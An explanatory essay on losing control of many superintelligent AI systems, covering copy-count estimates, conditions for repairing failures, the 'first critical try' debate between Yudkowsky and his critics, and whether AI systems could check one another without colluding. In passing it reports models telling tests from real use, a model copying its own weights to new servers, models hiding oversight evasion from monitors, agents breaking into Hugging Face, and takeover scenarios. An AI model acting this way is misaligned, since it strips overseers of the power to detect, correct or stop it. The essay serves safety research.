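# Losing control of many superintelligent AI systems at once, and why the failure may be impossible to repair

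## What it means to lose control of many AI systems, and what repair requires

In AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Researchers worry about it most for systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Companies would probably run very large numbers of such systems.

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail, finding out why, and changing the design before the next attempt. Aircraft became safe largely this way. The method works only if someone survives to make the repairs, and researchers disagree about whether it would still work for large numbers of highly capable AI agents. Much of the disagreement is about how much people can learn from the failures they survive.

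### Systems, agents and copies

Superintelligence means AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as equalling or surpassing people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. (More than 100 experts guided that report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and other researchers often borrow its definitions.)

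An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using software tools. It might create files, run programs, use websites or hand part of the job to another agent, with little or no human checking. The agent runs on a model, whose behaviour depends on its weights. These are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are adjusted by training rather than written by hand. After training, the developer can run the same weights on many machines at once, and each running instance is a copy. Copies start out identical but soon differ in what they have read and what they are working on.

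Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. It can fail without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The training had never distinguished getting the coin from going to that spot, so the agent looked aligned until the coin moved.

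Oversight means watching what AI systems do, judging it, and being able to correct or stop it. A person lacks oversight if they can read every step an agent takes but can't stop it, or if they have an off switch but can't tell when to use it.

### What counts as losing control

Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for cases where one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining it would be "extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that threatens a user doesn't meet this definition, because its developer can still take it offline.

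*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) points out that governments and companies need a response plan for cases where recovery is "extremely costly", but can only try to prevent cases where it is "impossible". The paper adds that an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction. People might survive but permanently lose the power to decide anything important.

Other definitions use different criteria. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes the risk as humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't mention cost, and it applies to a single model. If a company spent an afternoon unable to shut down one model, that would arguably meet the EU's definition but fall far short of the other.

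Loss of control can also happen without a revolt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases that involve one system or many, that are accidental or intentional, and in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. It also includes cases where AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control through over-reliance "passive" and concentrate on the "active" kind, where systems undermine the controls on them. They write that this requires a system that is able to undermine control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will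 catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Three meanings of "many"

"Many AI systems" can refer to three quite different situations, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

Losing control of many AI systems can mean losing control of many copies of one model. Companies already run copies in teams. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the examples of Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of Anthropic's Claude 4, and Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on the same task in parallel. Because the copies share their weights, they also share any flaws from training, and may fail together.

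"Many AI systems" can also mean different models from rival companies, with different weights, owners, safeguards and security. But the number of distinct top models may be small. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran one to three top models in a million copies, there would be "basically 10 minds". He counts all copies of a model as one mind, which is debatable, because copies with different instructions and histories can behave differently. Still, his estimate is a useful correction to the picture of millions of independent characters.

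Losing control of many AI systems can also mean losing control of an economy of interacting agents, in which systems belonging to thousands of firms and individuals trade, negotiate and delegate to one another. This can happen even if no single model is misaligned. Gruetzemacher describes agents that interact faster than people can follow, or that compete for a resource such as energy or financial liquidity and exhaust it before anyone intervenes. Bengio and colleagues caution that evidence of such failures in deployed systems was still limited in early 2026. Such an economy could also depend on very few models, since a hundred million agents, each with a different owner, might all run on weights from five companies.

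### How many copies one company can run

The number of copies follows from a division. Suppose a company has a cluster of chips that delivers 3×10^19 operations per second, and that each copy needs 2×10^14 operations per second. Then:

3×10^19 ÷ 2×10^14 = 150,000 copies.

The figure for each copy comes from a rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. A model performs about two operations per active parameter (roughly, each weight in use at that moment) for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with a trillion active parameters therefore needs about 2×10^12 operations per token, or 2×10^14 operations per second at 100 tokens per second. A trillion is a cautious choice because Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 has only 50 to 300 billion, and smaller models would allow more copies.

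These copies would also work faster than people. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which is 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or just over 8 tokens per second. A copy producing 100 tokens per second would be about twelve times as fast. It would also work through the night, so in 24 hours it would produce as many tokens as a person would in 36 working days. The whole cluster would produce as many tokens each day as a person would in 5.4 million working days.

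That last number may be too high, because an AI token may accomplish less work than a human one. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 needed roughly 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a person's working day of work on a set of software tasks. At that rate, the cluster's daily output falls to between about 160,000 and 1.6 million working days. The institute estimated that OpenAI's entire fleet was equivalent to 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and only for tasks that AI could already do. Such estimates are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

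The example cluster is modest compared with what leading AI developers already use. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about 10^25 operations a day to run models for users, roughly four times what the cluster delivers. The cluster is equivalent to around 125,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. At the end of 2025, the smallest of the five leading developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) was using the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s, and the largest, OpenAI, about 1.7 million. OpenAI's total had roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years.

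*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a larger population. Millions of instances of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together as human colleagues do. Amodei calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". At the low end of that speed range, the example cluster could run perhaps a tenth as many copies. At human speed it could run about 1.8 million, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may slow the copies down.

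Forecasts for the whole industry go higher. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, worked from projected shipments of memory chips, the scarcest component. They concluded that hardware produced over the following two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models, or billions on cheaper ones, although delays in building data centres could slow this. In 2022, Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* had already pointed out that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

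### Five conditions for repair

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned about using a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". His main reason was speed, since the damage may be complete before people understand what the machine is doing. He also wrote that nobody could train a machine for "push-button war" on real wars, because gathering enough experience "would probably see humanity already wiped out".

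An ordinary case shows what repair needs. In October 2018 and March 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators traced both crashes to flight-control software that pushed the nose down on the reading of a single faulty sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the type, Boeing rewrote the software so that it compared two sensors, and in November 2020 the US regulator cleared the aircraft to fly again. That repair depended on five conditions:

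1. Somebody notices the failure.
2. People survive it with their power to act intact.
3. Investigators can find the cause.
4. Engineers can apply the fix to every running system.
5. The fix still holds for the next, more capable system.

The 737 MAX met all five conditions, yet regulators grounded it only after a second crash. Large numbers of fast and capable AI systems make each condition harder to meet, some more than others.

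Noticing a failure gets harder mostly because the systems produce so much output. The 150,000 copies in the example would produce 15 million tokens per second, and reading all of it would take about 1.8 million people working without a break. The problem already exists on a small scale. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the heaviest users of its coding agent at the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over several agents at once, which is more than one person can watch. Developers can have AI systems monitor other AI systems, but then they have to trust the monitors. Greater capability also makes failures harder to notice. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can stay hidden until after release.

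Most failures will easily meet the condition that people survive. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, people's institutions still worked, and people can study what happened. The condition includes the words "with their power to act intact" to cover the cases that Gruetzemacher calls impossible, where people may be alive and understand what went wrong but be unable to do anything about it.

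Investigators of AI failures have an advantage over crash investigators because they can run the same weights on the same input as often as they like. But replaying a failure shows what the model did without explaining why. Bengio and colleagues write that even developers often cannot meaningfully explain a model's behaviour, and that when many agents interact, it may be hard to establish when and how a failure began. A wrong diagnosis can also make the problem worse. When developers penalise a model for evading oversight, it sometimes continues the unwanted behaviour but produces outputs that the monitor doesn't flag, so anyone reading the monitor's results would conclude that the repair had worked.

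Speed matters here too. The 737 MAX stayed grounded for twenty months while people worked out what to do. Each copy in the example gets through roughly a working year of tokens in a week. If the developer can halt all the copies, investigators can take as long as they need. Otherwise, the copies keep acting, and perhaps changing, during the investigation.

Having many systems makes the most difference when a fix has to be applied to every running one. The number of copies hardly matters if they are all on the developer's own servers, because the developer can change every copy by replacing one set of weights. But one company cannot patch a rival's models. Weights that anyone can download are even harder to fix, because their developer cannot call them back and users can strip out the safeguards. A copy might also leave the developer's servers altogether. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory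 study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been led to treat as its own weights to new servers. Gruetzemacher raises the possibility of dormant clones on scattered devices, which would restart once people relaxed their emergency measures. Missing one copy out of 150,000 might be acceptable when fixing an ordinary software bug, but it might not be if that copy can make more copies of itself.

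It is hardest to judge in advance whether a fix will hold for the next system. A new airliner obeys the same aerodynamics as the last one and is no better at finding gaps in its own safety software, but a more capable AI system may be. Bengio and colleagues write that early evidence suggests more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them. They also say it is unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for such systems. If lessons carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones, developers can do most of their learning on failures that people survive. Otherwise, the first systems able to disempower humanity would also be the first real test of the fix.

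## The argument that superintelligence allows no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for years that lessons from weaker AI systems will not carry over well enough to the first systems able to defeat humanity, and that a bad enough mistake with one of these systems will leave nobody to try again. Many researchers accept much of this argument but are far more hopeful than he is.

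### The premises

The most compact version is in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some level of capability, an AI system could kill everyone if it tried.
2. If a misaligned system at that level does try, people don't get another attempt. Yudkowsky calls the first time anyone runs such a system the "first critical try".
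3. So every failure that people can study and fix happens in a system that could not have won.
4. Systems that could win differ from systems that couldn't in ways that matter for alignment.
5. Methods that passed every test may therefore fail the first time they really have to work, and with present techniques they almost certainly will.

Step 3 follows almost by definition. If a developer tests a system in a position where it really could win, a bad result is the catastrophe itself. Testing a system that couldn't win doesn't show how it would behave if it could. Developers can try to fool a system into believing that it could win, but that works only while the system can't tell, and models are getting better at spotting tests.

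The argument depends mostly on step 4, for which Yudkowsky gives several reasons. A misaligned system that can't beat its overseers gains nothing by trying, so it may behave just as an aligned one would. Some problems may also appear only late, such as a system deliberately looking more aligned than it is to deceive its programmers. Yudkowsky suggests that someone who knows nothing else about the order in which problems appear might guess that this one comes about halfway through. Around half of the problems would then first appear in systems that may already be hiding things. A problem that developers patched in a weak system may also come back in a stronger one, and a fast gain in capability may break several safeguards at once. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, and for a very long time human behaviour roughly served that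 end. Then, within a very short time on an evolutionary scale, people invented contraception along with much else.

Researchers could try to produce in the laboratory the problems that would otherwise appear only in stronger systems. Yudkowsky grants that this would help to the extent that they predict all the problems, create every one of them in a weaker system, and find solutions that still work in the stronger one, but he doubts that they will manage all three.

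He writes that he would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, provided that it could also do something large enough to stop others from building a dangerous one. He also thinks alignment is possible in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he says, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but they lack the century of failed attempts that would normally produce the textbook.

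Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide history into "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only in the "before" period, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try". *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, stresses that the argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself at explosive speed. The AI in the book's takeover story can't improve itself much, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that the argument holds without that assumption.

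In the latest version, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky is more careful about what he denies. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He says that people do learn from weaker systems, that a takeover need not be instantaneous, and that he never expected a mathematical proof to make AI safe, but he claims that what people learn won't be enough. He also proposes the term "irretrievability" because many readers had taken "one shot" to mean something else.

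### What makes a try first, and what makes it critical

Matthew Barnett, a critic of Yudkowsky, asked in the comments under *Irretrievability* what the label "one-shot" adds. Extinction is irreversible whatever causes it, so if "one-shot" means only that, the label applies to every extinction threat and adds no new information.

One reply was that a try is critical when making it is likely to prevent further tries. Suppose an asteroid is approaching Earth. If there is time to send a mission, watch it fail and send another, people face only a deadline. If their only defence is a shield close to Earth that nobody can test until the asteroid arrives, they face a critical try. Launching a superintelligence is more like using the shield, because a misaligned one could stop people from launching another.

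In the same comments, Daniel Kokotajlo treats "first" as a matter of degree, so a try counts as more of a first the more it differs from everything before it. The first rocket to reach orbit was very much a first try, while launching a space capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is hardly one, even with new astronauts aboard. On this view, a developer can make a dangerous moment less of a first by rehearsing it realistically, or less critical by adding monitoring and redundancy so that a failure is survivable.

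Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a 2024 essay on first critical tries, connects the idea to what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. An AI system has one if it would succeed in killing or disempowering everyone if it tried. Once a system has that advantage, people are safe only if it chooses not to try, whereas before they were safe because it couldn't succeed. Carlsmith agrees that if such a moment comes, people need that choice to go well, but he adds three qualifications. First, the moment might never come for any single system if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each one, though it is harder to rule out for groups of systems acting together. Second, it may have no clear date, since successive systems could each have a somewhat better chance of succeeding. Third, a try that must not fail isn't necessarily difficult. Perhaps systems trained in the ordinary way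 don't scheme, in which case going ahead would be safe even though nobody had good enough reason to be sure of it.

That last possibility is easy to overlook in the argument about single attempts. "We only get one try" is a claim about how bad failure would be and the lack of retries, not about how likely failure is.

### Two space probes, a fortress and a loan

Yudkowsky relies heavily on analogies to argue that failure is likely. One is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. The engineers had expected that something would eventually need fixing, and had built the lander to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to manage the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything from Earth, including a correction, and the engineers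 never regained contact.

This supports the narrow but important point that the means of repair can break too. AI developers plan to rely on off switches, monitoring and retraining, and they can't use those tools to fix a failure that has disabled them. The case also shows how haste can let an error through. One reader asked why nobody had caught the error on a replica, and another answered that the engineers were short of time because a completely flat battery would have disabled the lander permanently. The analogy is weak on access, because NASA had one radio link to a machine on another planet, whereas a company can reach its own servers in many ways, including cutting the power, at least while all the copies are still on them. On the other hand, a misaligned AI might have a reason to disable the controls on it, which the lander did not.

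Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, supports step 4 more directly. NASA launched it in September 1992 and lost contact eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, had vacuum chambers for testing and understood the physics very well, but none of its tests had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood valves, and that the step from an AI that can be tested safely to one that could win is far larger than the step from a test chamber to space.

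Both claims seem right, but Mars Observer was chosen as an example after it failed, and plenty of new spacecraft work. In the comments, Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, gave rough figures for cubesats, very small satellites that university teams often build. Until about 2009, around half of them never made contact or went silent within days. The rate later fell to about a fifth. Wagner attributes most of the improvement to a few serious companies launching many near-identical satellites, and to beginners buying parts that had already flown. A beginner's satellite was still a first attempt, but fewer and fewer of its parts were new. AI developers who hope to approach dangerous capability in small steps are also counting on each new system being mostly familiar. For that to work, the parts they reuse must behave the same way in the new system as they did in the old one.

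Yudkowsky's military example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. French planners left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they expected a German army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross it, which would give them time to send more troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster than that, and France fell. Yudkowsky uses this example to answer the objection that people will get many chances to learn. France fought many small engagements and could lose some of them without losing the war, but it couldn't fight the war again. Similarly, a shoe company can redesign a shoe several times and still have only one chance to survive as a business. The invasion was also gradual, in that one battalion crossed after another, but France still had no time to rebuild its defences.

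A commenter who follows military historians objected that the Maginot Line did what it was meant to do, which was to force the war into one decisive battle in Belgium, and that the French army then lost that battle. Yudkowsky answered that French war games had revealed the weakness but the high command dismissed it. If so, the example is partly about people ignoring a test result, which is a different failing from having no informative test.

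Steve Byrnes raised a more basic objection. Germany also had only one attempt, and it won, so having a single attempt can't be what makes failure likely. Byrnes thinks the likelihood of failure depends mostly on how much the safe tests differ from the real situation and how hard the task is to begin with. He finds that Yudkowsky's essay covers the first at length and the second only a little, although he largely shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about the second.

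In response to his point, another reader asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would also have only one chance. It might, but other commenters pointed out that people might not notice a failed attempt, or might notice it and do nothing lasting about it. The AI, or a later one, could then try again, whereas people would have no second chance after a successful takeover.

The loan example is the shortest and probably the best. You can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because a patient thief will repay the ten dollars just as an honest borrower would. Unlike a valve or a fortress, the borrower understands the test and can act on that understanding. Even so, people do entrust others with billions. They look at a long record, raise the sums gradually, audit the accounts and keep the power to sue. Some of these safeguards have AI counterparts,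 and developers can also run thousands of copies of the same AI through a simulated billion-dollar decision, which no lender can do with a borrower. Yudkowsky would reply that theft becomes worthwhile only at the last step, and that a clever enough borrower will recognise the simulation.

### Christiano's reply and the quarrel over what Yudkowsky meant

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered the 2022 list within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He accused Yudkowsky of switching between two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second.

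Christiano gives several reasons. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to work on, and they can judge their progress against standards that nobody can yet meet for understanding how AI systems work internally. Developers can keep training as capability rises, so a safety method only has to carry over to a somewhat stronger system each time, not across one enormous jump. Christiano also expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with exotic technology, other AI systems will have either greatly sped up research or killed people in "more boring ways". He thinks researchers can study deception in advance. Failing to solve it would be fatal in itself, but solving it would let them study whatever it was hiding.

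The last argument works only if the solution to deception still holds as AI systems become more capable. Otherwise, researchers would believe they could see the remaining problems when they couldn't.

Christiano thinks AI systems may well disempower humanity deliberately and irreversibly, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that no current plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration. He also thinks companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

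Four years later the two sides were still arguing about who had misrepresented whom. In *Irretrievability* Yudkowsky accuses his opponents of being unable to hear a simple idea because they don't want to, and calls people who reason this way "disaster monkeys". In the comments Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, collected passages from Christiano, Carlsmith, Buck Shlegeris and Sam Marks that he said attacked a position Yudkowsky doesn't hold, though he became less sure about some of them as the discussion went on. Another commenter compared the mistake to a conversation in which Alice asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover her rent, and Bob accuses her of downplaying the fact that selling paintings brings in money.

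Some critics, in turn, suspect Yudkowsky of defending the modest claim that a critical try exists while using it to support the much stronger claim that nearly everything learned beforehand will fail. One commenter checked the 2022 text. *AGI Ruin* does say that people can "gather all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but it is extremely negative about what that information will be worth. The commenter rated Christiano's summary as a mild exaggeration and found nothing unfair in the other three summaries.

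That verdict seems about right for the wording, but it doesn't resolve the real disagreement. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI control, wrote in the same thread that the dispute has to be about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, and that Yudkowsky's examples can't settle how much does for AI. Marks then argued that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, and that work on weaker systems changes that chance substantially. In his view, how much the work helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how similar the systems are to stronger ones in the relevant respects. He thinks Yudkowsky often explains how such work could fail but seldom engages with the best reasons to expect it to succeed.

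### Whether gradual progress gives more than one attempt

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work, reject the picture more completely. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) question whether there will be a sharp line between "before" and "after". They argue that most technologies develop step by step. Unless AI leaps from helpless to all-powerful, people will spend a long time with systems that can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can correct problems as they appear.

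Barnett and his co-authors give Microsoft as an example of something that would be hard to switch off but couldn't easily take over the world. They also imagine people genetically engineering their children to be smarter over many generations. The descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but there would be many generations before that in which to notice trouble. Their main evidence is that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which they say happened because the company released the models, saw what went wrong and fixed it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would be another failure they expect people to learn from.

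Collier made a similar objection in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, arguing that people should get more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that gradual progress lets people practice on easier, related tasks, which is useful but insufficient because it isn't another shot at the same target. People may learn something from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but they don't gain experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. The reply adds that continuous progress need not be slow.

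Byrnes illustrated the general worry with the atomic bomb. Suppose you fear that a bomb of a certain size would set the atmosphere on fire. Testing one a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large, doesn't help unless you can explain how to predict the effects of the big explosion from the small ones. The case for gradualism requires a similar explanation for AI. The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 provides part of one, because fixes and methods carried over between systems of quite different ability. But none of those systems could have won a conflict with humanity, so the record doesn't show whether fixes and methods would carry over to a system that could, which is the step Yudkowsky is worried about.

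The intermediate cases are also a little less reassuring than they look. Microsoft consists of people who can quit, testify or refuse an order, and governments control it largely through those people. They might have no such means of controlling a company's AI copies. In the genetic case, one commenter under *Irretrievability* noted that if a generation turned out unusually aggressive or docile, its members would help to choose the traits of the next. An early mistake could then pass from one generation to the next while the change still looked gradual. Yudkowsky thinks that engineering humans would be significantly easier than aligning AI, but that it could also go irretrievably wrong on a large enough scale.

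The second complaint from Barnett and his co-authors, which gives their essay its title, is that a theory can't be tested if it only makes predictions about future superintelligences. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a model's real motives. Barnett and his co-authors reply that one could say the same of a colleague who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

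A LessWrong commenter who signs as S.K. answered them point by point. S.K. argued that no existing model could live independently of people or take over, so a model that tried would gain nothing. We should therefore expect to see no plots whether or not the models are aligned. This answer is fair, and it weakens the appeal to everyday experience. But evidence that fits both theories can't support Yudkowsky's either. More telling evidence would come from systems that believe they have a real opportunity to escape control, or from methods that read a model's aims directly instead of inferring them from its behaviour.

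Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, sees a different gap in the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shlegeris, who works on keeping possibly misaligned AI under control, is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he thinks the world will probably be different when superintelligence arrives. Fairly powerful AI may have been around for some time, and researchers will be much more used to seeing their systems do harmful things that nobody intended. To support the claim in their title, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that these differences don't matter, and Shlegeris says the book hardly discusses this. He would have agreed with a weaker thesis, that survival is uncertain and developers are not on course for justified confidence that their systems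 are safe.

A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED* similarly concluded that, without some radical discontinuity, the case for disaster may be plausible, but it is hard to see how disaster could be certain.

### How much depends on the last step

A simple formula shows why people who agree on most of the facts can end up so far apart. Divide the path to superintelligence into n levels of capability. Let p_k be the chance of an irrecoverable failure at level k, given that people have come through all the earlier levels. The chance of coming through every level is then

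S = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

The numbers below are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these risks.

| Assumed risks | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|
| Five levels at 10% each | 59% |
| Five levels at 5% each | 77% |
| Four levels at 2%, then one at 50% | 46% |
| Four levels at 1%, then one at 50% | 48% |
| Four levels at 2%, then one at 25% | 69% |

The top two rows roughly match the world Marks and Christiano have in mind, where risk is spread over many levels and steady safety work reduces it at each. Halving every risk raises survival from 59% to 77%. In the third row, people do better at the first four levels than in either of the top two rows but still end up worse off, because the lessons don't transfer to the last level. Halving the early risks again would add only two percentage points to survival, while halving the last one would add 23.

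To include transfer in the formula, suppose that the last level would carry a 50% risk if people had learned nothing useful beforehand, and that earlier lessons remove a fraction t of that risk. With a 2% risk at each of the first four levels, the chance of survival is 0.98⁴ × (1 − 0.5 × (1 − t)). This is 46% if t is 0, 69% if t is 0.5, and 88% if t is 0.9. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics is about the size of t. People can't estimate t from getting safely through the first four levels. Those levels may be safe mainly because the systems are too weak to do irrecoverable harm, and people would see the same run of successes whether t was 0 or 0.9.

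The formula can also overstate the risk. In the row with five risks of 10%, survival is 59% if the risks come from five separate dangers. But if they all reflect uncertainty about one fact, such as whether ordinary training produces systems that scheme, and the first level would settle it, the total risk is 10% and survival is 90%. This example puts numbers on Carlsmith's point about unknown but fixed facts. It is less reassuring if the fact can only be observed in systems that could win.

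Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next, and one misaligned generation could be enough to cause failure. He would give people about a two-thirds chance of success on a single try, allowing for the usual over-optimism about big projects. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of survival falls to 44%. After taking into account poor understanding of how AI works, secrecy and pressure from rivals, he puts the chance of failure at around 80% or 90% if companies stick to their present plans, though he says he has no good way of calculating this.

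If the critical tries never ended, even small risks would eventually make failure almost certain unless they shrank quickly enough, as another commenter noted. If the risk on try k is p_k = 1/(k + 1), the chance of surviving n tries is 1/(n + 1), which falls towards zero. If the risk is p_k = 1/(k + 1)² instead, that chance never falls below one half. Kokotajlo and Marks both expect the critical tries to end, because AI systems should at some point become able to handle the problem reliably from then on.

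### Handing the safety work to AI systems

Many of the more hopeful researchers expect to use AI systems that are about as capable as people, or somewhat more so, to do the research needed to align superintelligence. Christiano argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research overall, it should also speed up alignment research a great deal. People would still have to judge the results, but he thinks that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it.

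Yudkowsky disagrees, arguing in *AGI Ruin* that if people could follow all the consequences of an AI's plan, the plan would be too weak to solve the problem, and that if they can't, a misaligned AI could hide something from them. Alignment research may be especially hard to check because its most important result is a prediction about systems that nobody has run yet.

Handing over the work also makes it unclear which moment is the critical one. Greenblatt lists three candidates: the whole process of handing over, the first time the AI systems could take over if they all conspired (which might come well before superintelligence), and the launch of the superintelligence those systems eventually build. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in handing over to systems that will really do a good job, while avoiding an earlier takeover.

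The choice matters because the two dangers require different tests. If the danger is an early conspiracy, developers need to watch what their current systems do and limit what those systems can access. If it is bad research, developers need to know whether a system is trying its best. There may be no obvious sign when it isn't, so the work could look finished but be wrong, and people would then complete the handover without learning that anything had failed.

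Wagner finds the plan promising but gives the main reasons it might not work. AI may automate the research that makes systems more capable long before the research that makes them safe. Good alignment research may need a system that is already very intelligent and well aligned, in which case people would have to solve the problem before they could get help with it. Useful results may also arrive only after the systems doing the work are strong enough to take over.

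Even AI systems that do alignment research honestly and competently might not be enough. Kokotajlo's group has run exercises in which participants role-play the development of AI. He reports that in several of them, mildly superhuman systems warned their company's chief executive that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The players in charge overruled them because a delay would have let a rival pull ahead. These were role-playing games, so they provide little evidence of how often this would happen.

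Yudkowsky accepts that an aligned AI above some level of capability could easily align its successor. In the comments under *Irretrievability*, he doubts that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would reach that level. But he says he would count it as a victory if those geniuses could stabilise the world and were wise enough to notice that they couldn't align the next system.

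## Whether many superintelligent systems would keep one another in check

Most plans for overseeing AI systems smarter than people rely on other AI systems to do much of the monitoring. People have long checked each other in a similar way. An auditor doesn't have to be more honest than the accountants, as long as the auditor gains nothing by covering up for them. If superintelligent systems could check one another like this, people might not need to be sure that any single system is trustworthy.

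Checks between systems can fail in two ways. The systems may collude, cooperating against the interests of the people who deployed them. Or, without colluding, they may all fail to notice the same harmful act because they share a source of error, such as the same weights or training method. Researchers call this second case correlated failure.

### Drexler's case for dividing the work

The hopeful view owes most to the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued against picturing superintelligence as one mind with goals of its own. He proposed thinking of AI as a set of services, each doing a bounded task very well. Together, these services could do what people want from a superintelligent agent without anyone building one.

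*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's 2025 restatement, sketches how people might run a large project this way. Competing models propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose a plan, with advice from other systems that compete to find problems in it. Specialised agents carry out small steps within a budget and schedule, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people, who can change the plan. Drexler points out that human organisations already follow this pattern and do things no individual could.

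The obvious worry is that all these systems would conspire. Drexler answers that conspiracy depends on circumstances, which developers largely control.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | A single defector ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
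| Any system can communicate with any other | Information passes through a few limited channels |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

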